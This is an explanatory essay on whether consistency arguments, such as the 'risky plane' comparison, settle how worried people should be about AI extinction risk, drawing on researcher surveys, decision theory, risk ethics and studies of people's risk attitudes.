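# Comparing AI risk with other accepted risks: what consistency requires

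## What does the question about boarding a risky plane ask us to compare?

Some of the researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Others find this far-fetched. Because no such event has ever happened, neither side has past cases to count, so both compare AI with dangers that societies already live with, such as air travel, nuclear power, pandemics and climate change. Many of these comparisons are consistency arguments, according to which someone who accepts or rejects one risk must treat another the same way. The best-known example is the question of who would board a plane with a ten percent chance of crashing. People who think the fear of AI is overblown also argue from consistency, saying that the worriers put up with other dangers just as bad.

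### The plane question from 2023 to 2026

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, made the comparison famous in a March 2023 talk called "The AI Dilemma". They said that half of AI researchers saw at least a ten percent chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. Harris then imagined that half of the engineers who made a plane say there is "a 10% chance that everybody goes down", and asked, "Would you get on that plane?" Raskin used the same comparison with the NBC anchor Lester Holt soon afterwards. The page for Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) lists the claim about half of AI researchers as its first takeaway.

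In Harris's example, half of the plane's engineers give it a ten percent chance of crashing and the other half give a lower figure, so the average estimate is below ten percent. It would be closer to five percent if the second group thought the plane perfectly safe. Most later retellings leave out the engineers' disagreement.

The comparison came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above ten percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing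 before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This version replaces the poll of engineers with one senior insider and places the danger in future aircraft. The older form returned on 30 November in *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, by the pseudonymous writer BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026), which started from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction and added a bottle of water with a ten percent chance of containing poison.

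Researchers call such a number a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who give these estimates have overlapping worries, but they define the outcome differently and use different time spans, so their numbers do not measure the same event. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list two higher figures alongside Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put extinction at about 50 percent without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers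 reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### The surveys behind "half of AI researchers"

Harris's figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, conducted in the summer of 2022. Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun wrote to about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. They received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

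One question asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5 percent, so at least half of the respondents gave it 5 percent or more. A quarter gave it zero, and 48 percent gave it 10 percent or more.

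Two randomly chosen groups also answered a question about extinction itself. In one group, 149 people estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". Their median was 5 percent. In the other group, 162 people estimated the chance that humans' inability to control AI would have that result, and their median was 10 percent. Harris's line matches this second question. It is odd that the second median is higher, since losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction and cannot be likelier than all the ways combined. AI Impacts suggested that the gap might come from chance differences between the groups or from people's tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one.

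The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* that the claim about half of AI researchers was false. Weiss-Blatt cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who counted only 81 people, in a field of hundreds of thousands, who had given a probability of ten percent or higher. Weiss-Blatt also objected to the vague word "disempowerment", the missing time frame, the lack of peer review and AI Impacts' funding, much of which came from organisations already concerned about extinction.

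Harris's arithmetic is correct, since 81 is half of 162, but there is a dispute over whether 162 people can represent a profession. Sample size is the lesser problem, because a random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The other respondents didn't skip the question. Grace explained in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group assigns questions at random so that it can ask more of them, and that nearly everyone also answers the general question about extremely bad outcomes. In 2022, 559 people answered that general question, and almost half of them gave ten percent or more. Nonresponse is a bigger problem, because it is harder to know what the 83 percent who never replied would have answered. Harris also left out the question's words about disempowerment, which people might survive, unlike the crash in Harris's example.

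AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale in October 2023, inviting around 20,000 authors from six publication venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which has since passed peer review.

| Year | Outcome to estimate | People answering | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
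| 2022 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment through inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 50% |
| 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 2023 | The same, within a hundred years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

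"About half" is therefore a fair summary for some wordings and too high for others. The figure also depends on which average is used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that the 2023 question, which 1,321 people answered, had a median of 5 percent but a mean of 16.2 percent. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up.

Several researchers distrusted the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told *Scientific American*, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that most respondents were probably not analyzing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions specified no mechanism for extinction. Grace responds well to the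 suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part, pointing out that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5 percent. That does not make the estimates accurate, and Grace regards them as rough guesses.

Surveys that ask other questions or poll other groups get different results. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What worries you most about AI?", and only about 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation all ranked higher. The two results can both be true, since a researcher may put extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fraud. The contrast is sharper in a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests)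 gave a median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, while the AI experts in that study gave 3 percent. Even the superforecasters' figure would mean one crash in about 260 flights if applied to aviation, so the plane question keeps some of its force at numbers much lower than ten percent.

Newer evidence is patchy. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when Grace wrote the FAQ in October 2025. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. People with very different levels of p(doom) can favour that policy, though. In March 2026 Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. Among the 89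 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. The audience had chosen to come, and they answered on the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Still, a shift of some twenty points after an hour's discussion suggests that many people are not firmly committed to their estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) covers the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the 2023 question. Since such models learn from human writing, their answers are hardly an independent check.

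### What the two arguments have in common

Probability is how likely a harm is, and severity is how bad it would be. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) applies this calculation to a research programme that cuts the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. Because extinction would kill everyone alive, the expected saving is more than eight million lives.

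Exposure means who faces the harm, and how often or for how long. The plane's ten percent applies to a single flight, so a passenger who took ten such flights would have about a 65 percent chance of dying. Hubinger's ten percent applies to all of humanity over a decade, which is roughly one percent a year if the risk is spread evenly over that time. Most of the survey questions have no time period.

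A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given harm that a person or regulator will accept. Someone who refuses to board Harris's plane has a threshold below ten percent for dying on a flight. We can't tell from the refusal how far below ten percent it is, or what threshold the same person would set for other risks.

In full, the plane argument runs like this:

1. A sensible person would refuse to board a plane with a ten percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on board.
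2. Many of the people who build AI see at least a ten percent chance that it will cause human extinction or something comparably bad.
3. Their estimates deserve the same trust as the estimates of a plane's engineers.
4. (Hidden premise) No relevant difference separates boarding the plane from going ahead with advanced AI.
5. Therefore, a sensible person would refuse to go ahead with advanced AI.

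Harris stated the first two premises and suggested the third by comparing AI researchers to engineers. People usually leave the fourth unstated. A relevant difference is a feature of one risk that justifies treating it differently from another. Planes and AI systems differ in countless ways, most of them irrelevant, so a critic has to find a relevant one. That difference may also strengthen the argument. If extinction is far worse than a plane crash, the risk threshold for AI should perhaps be well below the threshold for flying.

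The counter-charge has the same structure:

1. You accept or ignore risk X.
2. Risk X is at least as serious as the risk from AI.
3. (Hidden premise) No relevant difference separates risk X from the risk from AI.
4. Therefore, your worry about AI is not reasonable.

X might be driving, nuclear war or the next pandemic. Weiss-Blatt and van Erven make a related complaint that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already does, but they are criticising a public debate more than any individual's inconsistency. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because a person who ignores X and worries about AI could become consistent by worrying about X too. Gowers, whose "anxiety of choice" had long been climate change, also compared risks. On noticing that AI had received much less thought, Gowers decided to study the question, without dismissing it or becoming alarmed.

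Both arguments depend on the hidden premise, and people who reject it usually point to one of five features. The first is benefit. A patient may accept dangerous surgery because the disease is worse, and AI might cure diseases, whereas the traveller can take another plane. The second is consent, since a passenger can refuse to board but most people have no such choice about AI. The third is control, meaning whether anyone can reduce the danger once the journey has begun. The fourth is reversibility, meaning whether survivors could recover and learn from the disaster, as investigators do after a crash. The fifth is the quality of the estimate. Engineers can draw on tests and crash records, but Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to Hubinger's figure, arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of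 predicting one.

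## Does rationality require the same risk tolerance for every hazard?

Consistency arguments about AI would be easier to win if rationality required people to tolerate every hazard to the same degree. Someone who refused a ten percent chance of dying on a plane would then have to refuse a ten percent chance of dying anywhere else, and the premise that the two risks don't differ in any relevant way would hardly need defending.

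Whether rationality requires the same risk tolerance for every hazard depends on what "the same risk tolerance" means. It could mean a single risk threshold, such as refusing anything with more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death, whatever the benefit. It could also mean a single risk attitude, which is how much weight a person gives to bad outcomes relative to good ones when the odds are fixed. Or it could mean a single rate of exchange between safety and other goods, so that for every hazard a person or government gives up the same amount for the same reduction in the chance of death.

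Economists express that rate as the value of a statistical life, the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. They calculate it by dividing the cost of a small risk reduction by the size of the reduction. A government that will spend $10 per person to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death values a statistical life at $10 million. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk is worth running for any benefit above $10, and a one-in-a-thousand risk for any benefit above $10,000. So a government that keeps to one rate will accept different probabilities of death, depending on the benefit.

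### How the threshold depends on the stakes

The standard theory of rational choice tells people to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. Suppose someone can take a gamble or leave it. If it succeeds, the person gains B compared with leaving it. If it fails, which has probability p, the person loses L. The expected utility of the gamble is then

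(1 − p)B − pL.

Leaving the gamble counts as zero, so the gamble is worth taking when this sum is above zero. That happens when B is greater than p(B + L), or

p < B/(B + L).

The right-hand side is the risk threshold. It is 50 percent when the gain and the loss are equal, and 1 percent when the loss is 99 times the gain.

Suppose a traveller expects to live another forty years, values each year equally, and thinks a holiday abroad is worth two extra days of life. For the flight, B is two days and L is forty years, or about 14,600 days, so the traveller should board only if the chance of a fatal crash is below about 1 in 7,300.

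Suppose the same person then develops a disease that will kill them within a year. An operation would restore the full forty years if it succeeded and kill them immediately if it failed. B is now 39 years and L is one year, which gives a threshold of 39/40, or 97.5 percent. The person's values are the same as they were at the airport, but the highest acceptable chance of death is about 7,000 times greater.

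The formula also implies that boarding Harris's plane, which has a ten percent chance of crashing, is worthwhile only if the gain is more than a ninth of the loss. For this traveller, the trip would have to be worth almost four and a half years of life. No holiday is worth that much, but a seat on the last flight out of a besieged city might be. People's refusal to board therefore depends as much on the trip as on their tolerance for risk.

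People measure B and L against what they would otherwise do. If an equally good and perfectly safe plane leaves an hour later, the benefit of taking the risky plane shrinks from a holiday to an hour saved, and the threshold drops to about 1 in 350,000.

A change in the possible loss can have just as large an effect. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) describes someone who checks a revolver while looking for mislaid ammunition and concludes that it is empty. Another person then points the revolver at the checker's head and asks whether it is all right to pull the trigger. The chance of an overlooked cartridge is the same, but a mistake would now be fatal. Hansson thinks the checker can say no without being unreasonable or inconsistent.

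### Adding an attitude to risk

Expected utility theory has no separate place for caution, which the philosopher Lara Buchak thinks is a defect. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, she explains why with two imaginary people who both prefer a certain $50 to a coin flip between nothing and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first, but he dislikes the chance of ending up with nothing. An expected-utility theorist has to explain both choices by supposing that the second $50 is worth less to them than the first, which is true only of Alice.

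Some common preferences don't fit expected utility theory. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example. Most people would rather have a 10 percent chance of $5 million than an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Most would also rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. If u(x) is the value a person places on x, the first preference requires 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) to be greater than 0.11u($1m), and the second requires it to be smaller. No values can satisfy both, although each preference seems sensible.

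The economist Matthew Rabin raised another problem. Suppose someone would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If that person maximizes expected utility and values each extra dollar no more than the last, they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large, which hardly anyone would do. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, replies that the result is less damaging for a single person at a single time, because few people would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Armendt, for example, would take it with an extra $100,000 in the bank.

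Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a third ingredient to values and probabilities. The calculation starts from the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least. It then adds each possible improvement on that outcome. Expected utility would multiply an improvement by q, the probability of getting it. Buchak multiplies it by r(q), where r is a "risk function" that describes the person's attitude. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

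u(worst) + r(q) × [u(best) − u(worst)].

Here r(q) is the weight a person gives to a probability q of an improvement. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², the person is cautious and gives an 80 percent chance of an improvement a weight of only 64 percent.

*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) applies the theory to a choice between a dull, stable job worth 4 units and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of failing (worth 1 unit), a 50 percent chance of moderate success (4), a 29 percent chance of great success (6) and a 1 percent chance of spectacular success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximizer narrowly prefers it. With r(q) = q², which describes a cautious person, its value falls to 3.10, and that person keeps the stable job. With r(q) equal to the square root of q, which describes someone drawn to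 risk, its value rises to 4.88. All three people agree about the odds and about how good each outcome would be.

The threshold can be reworked in the same way. The worst outcome is now −L, the best is B, and the chance of getting the best is 1 − p. The gamble is worth taking when −L + r(1 − p)(B + L) is above zero. For r(q) = q², this gives

p < 1 − √(L/(B + L)).

When B equals L, the threshold is 1 minus the square root of one half, or about 29 percent, compared with 50 percent under expected utility. For the person drawn to risk, it is 75 percent. The table applies both theories to the traveller's choices.

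| Choice | Gain if it succeeds | Loss if it fails | Threshold, expected utility | Threshold, r(q) = q² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky flight that saves an hour | 1 hour | 40 years | 1 in 350,000 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Holiday flight | 2 days | 40 years | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 14,600 |
| Gamble with equal stakes | Equal to the loss | Equal to the gain | 50% | 29% |
| Life-saving operation | 39 years | 1 year | 97.5% | 84% |

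Someone with a fixed attitude to risk can still have different thresholds for different hazards. Caution lowers every threshold but leaves them very far apart. When the gain is tiny compared with the loss, squaring the probability cuts the threshold roughly in half, while the thresholds for the holiday flight and the operation differ by a factor of thousands. Even someone with the extreme risk function r(q) = q¹⁰ would accept a 31 percent chance of dying in the operation but refuse a holiday flight with a crash risk above about 1 in 73,000.

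One can invent an attitude that applies the same risk tolerance to every hazard. Let r(q) be zero for probabilities below 90 percent and one for probabilities of 90 percent or more. Someone with this risk function would accept any gamble with a failure rate of 10 percent or less and refuse all others. They would run a 9 percent risk of death for an ice cream, but would refuse an operation with an 11 percent death rate even if the disease was certain to kill them. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that functions of this kind conflict with Buchak's view of how people reason from ends to means. On that view, improving any possible outcome should make a gamble at least slightly better, but a person with this function ignores most improvements.

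Easwaran also extends the theory to people who give infinite weight to the worst outcome. Their threshold is zero for every choice in the table. They would refuse even the operation, since dying on the operating table is worse than dying in a year.

### Must a person have only one attitude?

Buchak lets people choose their own risk function but expects each person to use the same one for every gamble. Armendt questions this requirement using two gambles with the same odds. In the first, a person may gain or lose ten units of value, about as much as an unexpected $100. In the second, the person may gain or lose a billion units, and the loss would be something like slow death by torture. Under Buchak's theory, anyone who applies a more cautious risk function to the second gamble is irrational. Armendt compares this to an imaginary traffic law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit in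 any way they like, as long as they do it the same way every time, and it isn't obvious why anyone would want such a law.

Buchak could answer that people have to compare choices across different parts of life, which is hard to explain if each part has its own rules. Armendt is not convinced that a norm allowing more caution in some areas amounts to several norms. People do seem to have more than one attitude to risk, since many buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Armendt notes that a single risk function cannot reproduce all the common ways people treat gains and losses differently, but this does not settle whether all those habits are rational.

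Philosophers have not settled which theory is right. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, argue that expected utility theory forbids too many reasonable preferences and that existing alternatives, including Buchak's, are also inadequate. Defenders of expected utility would say that everyone should have the same neutral attitude to risk. Buchak would say that each person should have a single attitude, though it may differ between people, and Armendt would say that even this may be too strict. The disagreement matters less for the plane argument, because on all three views a person may reasonably refuse a ten percent risk in one place and accept it in another.

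Buchak's view matters more when two people argue with each other. If it is right, they could agree on p(doom), on how bad extinction would be and on how much good AI could do, and still reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. Neither could then use a consistency argument to show that the other was irrational.

### Why comparing the size of risks is not enough

Hansson (2004) named the "sheer size fallacy", the common argument that people should accept risk Y because it is smaller than risk X, which they already accept. Curry's *Fallacies of risk* reprints Hansson's example, the claim that we must accept a chemical exposure because it is less dangerous than lightning. But nobody has to choose between the chemical and lightning. If the chemical is a pesticide, the useful comparison is with other pesticides, or with ways of growing the crop without any.

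Hansson adds that people usually accept a risk as part of a package that also includes its benefits and perhaps other things that bear on the decision. Someone who argues from sheer size considers p and perhaps L in the threshold formula, but leaves out B. A driver who accepts the danger of the road to get to work has not agreed to accept every smaller danger that brings no benefit.

The converse fallacy is to conclude that people should reject risk Y because they reject a smaller risk X. The plane question has this form when people ask it without further argument. A critic on the opposing side commits the original fallacy by telling someone who drives to work to stop worrying about AI. Curry, a climate scientist, found the same symmetry in arguments over climate policy and remarked that all of Hansson's fallacies "cut both ways".

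Still, the label does not refute the fuller versions of the two arguments, which add the premise that the risks do not differ in any relevant way. Anyone who can support that premise has not committed the fallacy. Comparisons of size can also disprove sweeping claims. For example, someone who drives across the country for a concert accepts more than a one-in-a-million chance of death, so they don't believe that no benefit could justify a risk of that size.

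Risks of the same size may deserve different treatment. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people will die with a 1 in 10 chance that ten people will die. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but there can be moral reasons to regard one risk as worse. Hansson also points out that it makes a difference whether someone risks their own life or somebody else's to get rich.

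The formula has no obvious place for this last point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a traditional division of labor in which moral philosophers judge actions whose results are known, and decision theorists then add the probabilities without further moral input. If Hansson is right, that division fails, because putting another person in danger raises moral questions of its own. One could try to include the wrong done to that person in L, or treat it as a separate limit on what anyone may do. Either way, two gambles with the same deaths and the same odds can differ morally.

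### The argument over uniform standards

In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson extends the criticism from individuals to governments. The fifth myth is that all sectors of society should decide on safety measures by the same standards. Hansson calls this the "technocratic dream". Analysts would calculate the risks from railways, workplaces, chemicals and cancer screening by one method, and then divide the money to minimize the total risk.

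Hansson objects that safety is always part of some larger question. Traffic safety is connected to town planning, and workplace safety to labour law and how firms organize work. Breast screening has social and psychological effects besides preventing deaths. A single calculation for all sectors would ignore these concerns and the sectors' different decision-making procedures, and Hansson considers such a calculation incompatible with democracy as we know it.

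There is also a serious case for applying the same risk tolerance to every hazard, because unequal tolerances can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose a transport ministry spends $10 million on railway signals for each death it prevents, while crash barriers on country roads would prevent a death for every $1 million. Moving $10 million from signals to barriers would result in one more railway death and ten fewer road deaths, saving nine more lives for the same money. Officials who keep the present division owe an explanation for those nine deaths, and saying that railways are different is a weak one.

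In *Risk Equity*, the economist Viscusi (2000) argues that governments would save more lives and treat people more fairly if the cost per life saved were the same in every area of policy. Viscusi does not want every risk to be equally small, and lists the worry that hypothetical individual risks might be too great as one of the concerns that lead to inefficient policy.

Equal rates will usually produce unequal risks. As the ministry builds more barriers, it will run out of the most dangerous bends, and each further life will cost more to save. It should stop moving money to the roads when the last million buys as much safety there as on the railways. A journey by road may then still be many times more dangerous than one by rail, because roads are harder to make safe. If the ministry insisted on equal danger per journey, it would have to keep spending on roads long after the same money could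 save more people elsewhere. The case against uneven standards therefore supports a single rate of exchange between money and safety and counts against a single maximum probability of harm. It doesn't show which risk attitude a person should have.

Even supporters of equal rates allow exceptions. Kniesner and Viscusi (2023), in *Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs*, start from the same value of a statistical life for everyone. But they would let the US Federal Aviation Administration use a higher value than the rest of the Department of Transportation, because air passengers tend to be richer and pay for the extra safety in their fares. This exception is sensible, and it shows that the argument about the nine lives applies only when money saved on one hazard can be spent on another. The ministry could move its money from rails to roads, but if an airline spent less on safety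 and cut its fares, passengers would keep the savings and the money would not go to road safety.

People who agree that the rate should be uniform can still disagree about whether it should apply to lives or to years of life. An official who pays the same for every life will pay more per year of life for the old than for the young, so nobody can equalize both. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency, assessing an air pollution plan, valued saving the lives of people aged 65 and over at 37 percent less than saving other lives, because older people have fewer years left. After newspaper headlines such as "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off", the agency gave up the discount.

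Hansson's deeper objection is that general-purpose prices don't help with decisions about life and death. In a passage Curry reprints, Hansson describes the "fallacy of pricing", the step from saying that we must weigh risks against benefits to saying that we must put a price on the risks. Hansson argues that what people will pay to save a life depends on the circumstances, and that a price hides the moral dilemma. That may be a good reason not to decide by formula. But officials with a limited budget trade lives against money whether or not they write down a price, and if they never work out the rate, they will not notice when they are paying ten times as much to save a life in one place as in another.

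Hansson and Viscusi disagree less than they seem to. Hansson shows that sectors differ in ways that a count of deaths leaves out, which may justify paying more to prevent some deaths than others. Viscusi's argument applies fully where no such difference exists, or where the difference is a poor reason for spending more. For example, societies spend far more per life on rescuing identified people, such as trapped miners, than on preventing the deaths of people nobody can name in advance. Hansson concedes that this preference is not easy to defend, since the suffering seems to be the same in both cases.

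### What consistency forbids

Rationality does not require the same risk threshold for every hazard, and it may not even require the same attitude to risk. But it does rule out judging two choices differently when their benefits, losses, odds and moral features are all alike. A patient who agrees to an operation on hearing that 90 percent of patients survive it, but refuses on hearing that 10 percent die, is being inconsistent because both descriptions give the same odds. Armendt defends the view that people may treat gains and losses differently, but does not defend reversals of this kind.

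The same principle applies to choices that differ, as long as one is better in some respect and worse in none. Someone who would run a 2 percent risk of death for a certain benefit cannot refuse a 1 percent risk of the same death for the same benefit, if the moral features are also the same. This principle follows from both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory, and Easwaran mentions a suggestion that it may be the only one that all reasonable theories of choice share. The sheer size argument is therefore right that a smaller risk is easier to accept when everything else is at least as good.

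A difference between two risks can justify different verdicts only if the person would treat it as a reason in other cases too. Otherwise nobody would ever be inconsistent, because a person could always say that one plane was blue and the other white. Someone who refuses Harris's plane but would go ahead with AI at the same odds has not yet contradicted themselves, but they have to name a larger gain, a smaller loss or a moral difference. They also have to count that feature in favor of other risks that share it, even ones they would rather refuse.

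## Are people's own attitudes to risk alike from one part of life to another?

People who are more willing than their peers to take risks in one part of life tend to be slightly more willing in others, but the link is too weak to predict much about any one person. This evidence falls between two views. Many economists assume that attitudes to risk carry over when they estimate people's caution from one kind of choice and apply the figure to another. Many psychologists doubt that people have a general attitude to risk. Those who say that a smoker has no business worrying about AI assume that each person has a single attitude to risk, which should show in everything they do.

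### Insurance and pensions

Insurance choices are good evidence because people make them with their own money. *How General Are Risk Preferences* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2012) studied 12,752 employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, which introduced new benefit plans in 2004. The employees chose how much insurance to buy for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, and short-term and long-term disability. They also chose how much of their contributions to a 401(k), an American retirement savings account, to put into the safest funds.

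The researchers checked whether the employees who were most cautious in one choice were also the most cautious in the others. A correlation of 1 would mean that the employees ranked in the same order on both choices, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. The average correlation across all pairs of choices was between 0.16 and 0.26, depending on the method. It was higher for similar choices, at 0.77 between the two kinds of disability insurance and 0.55 between health and drug insurance. Between the retirement account and any kind of insurance, the correlation was at most about 0.07.

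A low correlation doesn't prove that people's attitudes differ from one risk to another. Suppose one kind of insurance is so cheap that everyone except the boldest employee buys it, and another is so expensive that only the most cautious employee does. The two sets of choices will hardly correlate, even if each employee has the same attitude to both risks. Einav and colleagues also found a correlation of only about 0.20 between the same employees' health insurance choices in 2003 and 2004, when the options changed. Compared with that, the correlations between different kinds of insurance look fairly strong.

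The researchers then asked how many employees could have made all six choices with the same attitude to risk. Just over 30 percent could, even though the model allowed the whole workforce to be more cautious about some risks than others. But the model also assumed that employees in the same group expected the same costs, so someone who bought generous dental insurance because they knew their teeth were bad could look inconsistent.

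Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts*, set a stricter test. They asked whether a single level of caution could explain the deductibles (the part of a claim the customer pays) that each household chose for car and home insurance, and rejected the idea. Many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars. The test assumes that households maximize expected utility and know their true chances of making a claim. A household that overestimated the risk of fire would look unusually cautious about its home, and a household that followed Buchak's theory with a single risk function might also fail the test.

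The size of the possible loss also matters. *Different Contexts* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) compared households' choices of three property deductibles and two liability insurance limits. Households that were more cautious in one choice were also more cautious in others with similar stakes, but not in those with stakes of a very different size. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. The gap in stakes between a damaged car and human extinction is much larger than the gap between a damaged car and a liability claim, so people's insurance choices are probably a poor guide to how cautious they will be about AI.

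### Risks that don't involve money

Psychologists have studied a wider range of risks, mostly with questionnaires. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) introduced the best-known one, now called DOSPERT (Domain-Specific Risk-Taking), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*. They asked 560 students at Ohio State University how likely they were to do 101 risky things, and kept the 50 most useful questions. These covered money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The activities included co-signing a friend's car loan, driving home after three drinks, bungee jumping, cheating in an exam and defending an unpopular view at a social occasion.

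The researchers classified 116 of the students who came back a month later. A student counted as risk-seeking in a domain if their score was more than one standard deviation above the group's average, and as risk-averse if it was more than one below. Nobody was risk-averse in all five domains, and only four students were risk-seeking in all five.

Weber and colleagues concluded that risk-taking is highly specific to each domain, but there is also some consistency in their data. In the original group, the average correlation between domains was 0.44. Of the 116 students, 41 were in the middle band in all five domains, compared with the 19 or so expected if the domains were unrelated.

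Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, found that risk-taking varied seven times as much within one person's answers as between people. This is weaker evidence against a general tendency to take risks than it may seem. Most people would sooner argue at a party than cheat in an exam, so each person's answers would vary a great deal even if the same people were the boldest in every domain.

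### Why different behaviour can come from the same attitude

A student who skis but never gambles might enjoy danger on the slopes and dislike it at the card table. The student might also dislike danger everywhere, and think that skiing is safer or more fun. Weber and colleagues separated these explanations with a simple equation:

willingness = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c.

The number b measures how a person responds to risk as they see it. It is negative for someone who avoids perceived risk and positive for someone who seeks it. Weber and colleagues cite earlier research which found that entrepreneurs differed from other managers mainly in being more optimistic about the dangers. Entrepreneurs looked bold to outsiders, but they liked risk no more than other managers did.

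The returning students rated the risks and benefits of all 50 activities, and the researchers estimated a and b for each student in each domain. Of the 116 students, 99 were averse to perceived risk in at least one domain and not drawn to it in any. Most students who said they would do risky things therefore seem to have thought the activities were fairly safe or well worth the danger.

This result shows that people usually dislike risk, but not that they dislike it equally in every part of life. On a five-point scale, a one-point rise in perceived risk lowered willingness by an average of 0.28 points for financial risks and only 0.10 for health risks. The students most averse to risk in one domain were not reliably the most averse in another. But each estimate was based on only ten activities, so random error could have hidden a real connection.

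The ratings may also be biased. Students who expected large benefits from an activity tended to see little risk in it. Some may have called an activity safe because they liked it, in which case their willingness to do it partly shaped their view of the risk, rather than the reverse.

### A general tendency, but a weak one

For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. The measures included questions about people's willingness to take risks, reports of how often they did things like smoking and gambling, and laboratory tasks, most of which paid money. The researchers looked for a general factor, a shared tendency behind many measures, much as psychologists use general intelligence to explain why people who do well on one mental test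 often do well on others.

The researchers found a general factor in people's willingness to take risks. Their statistical model explained 31 percent of the variation in the measures, and the general factor accounted for 61 percent of that, or about 19 percent of the total. The rest of the explained variation came from seven narrower factors, including health, finance, recreation, traffic and work. When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their scores on the general factor correlated at 0.85 with their earlier scores, so the tendency is fairly stable. But it was almost unrelated to behavior in the laboratory tasks, which barely correlated even with one another.

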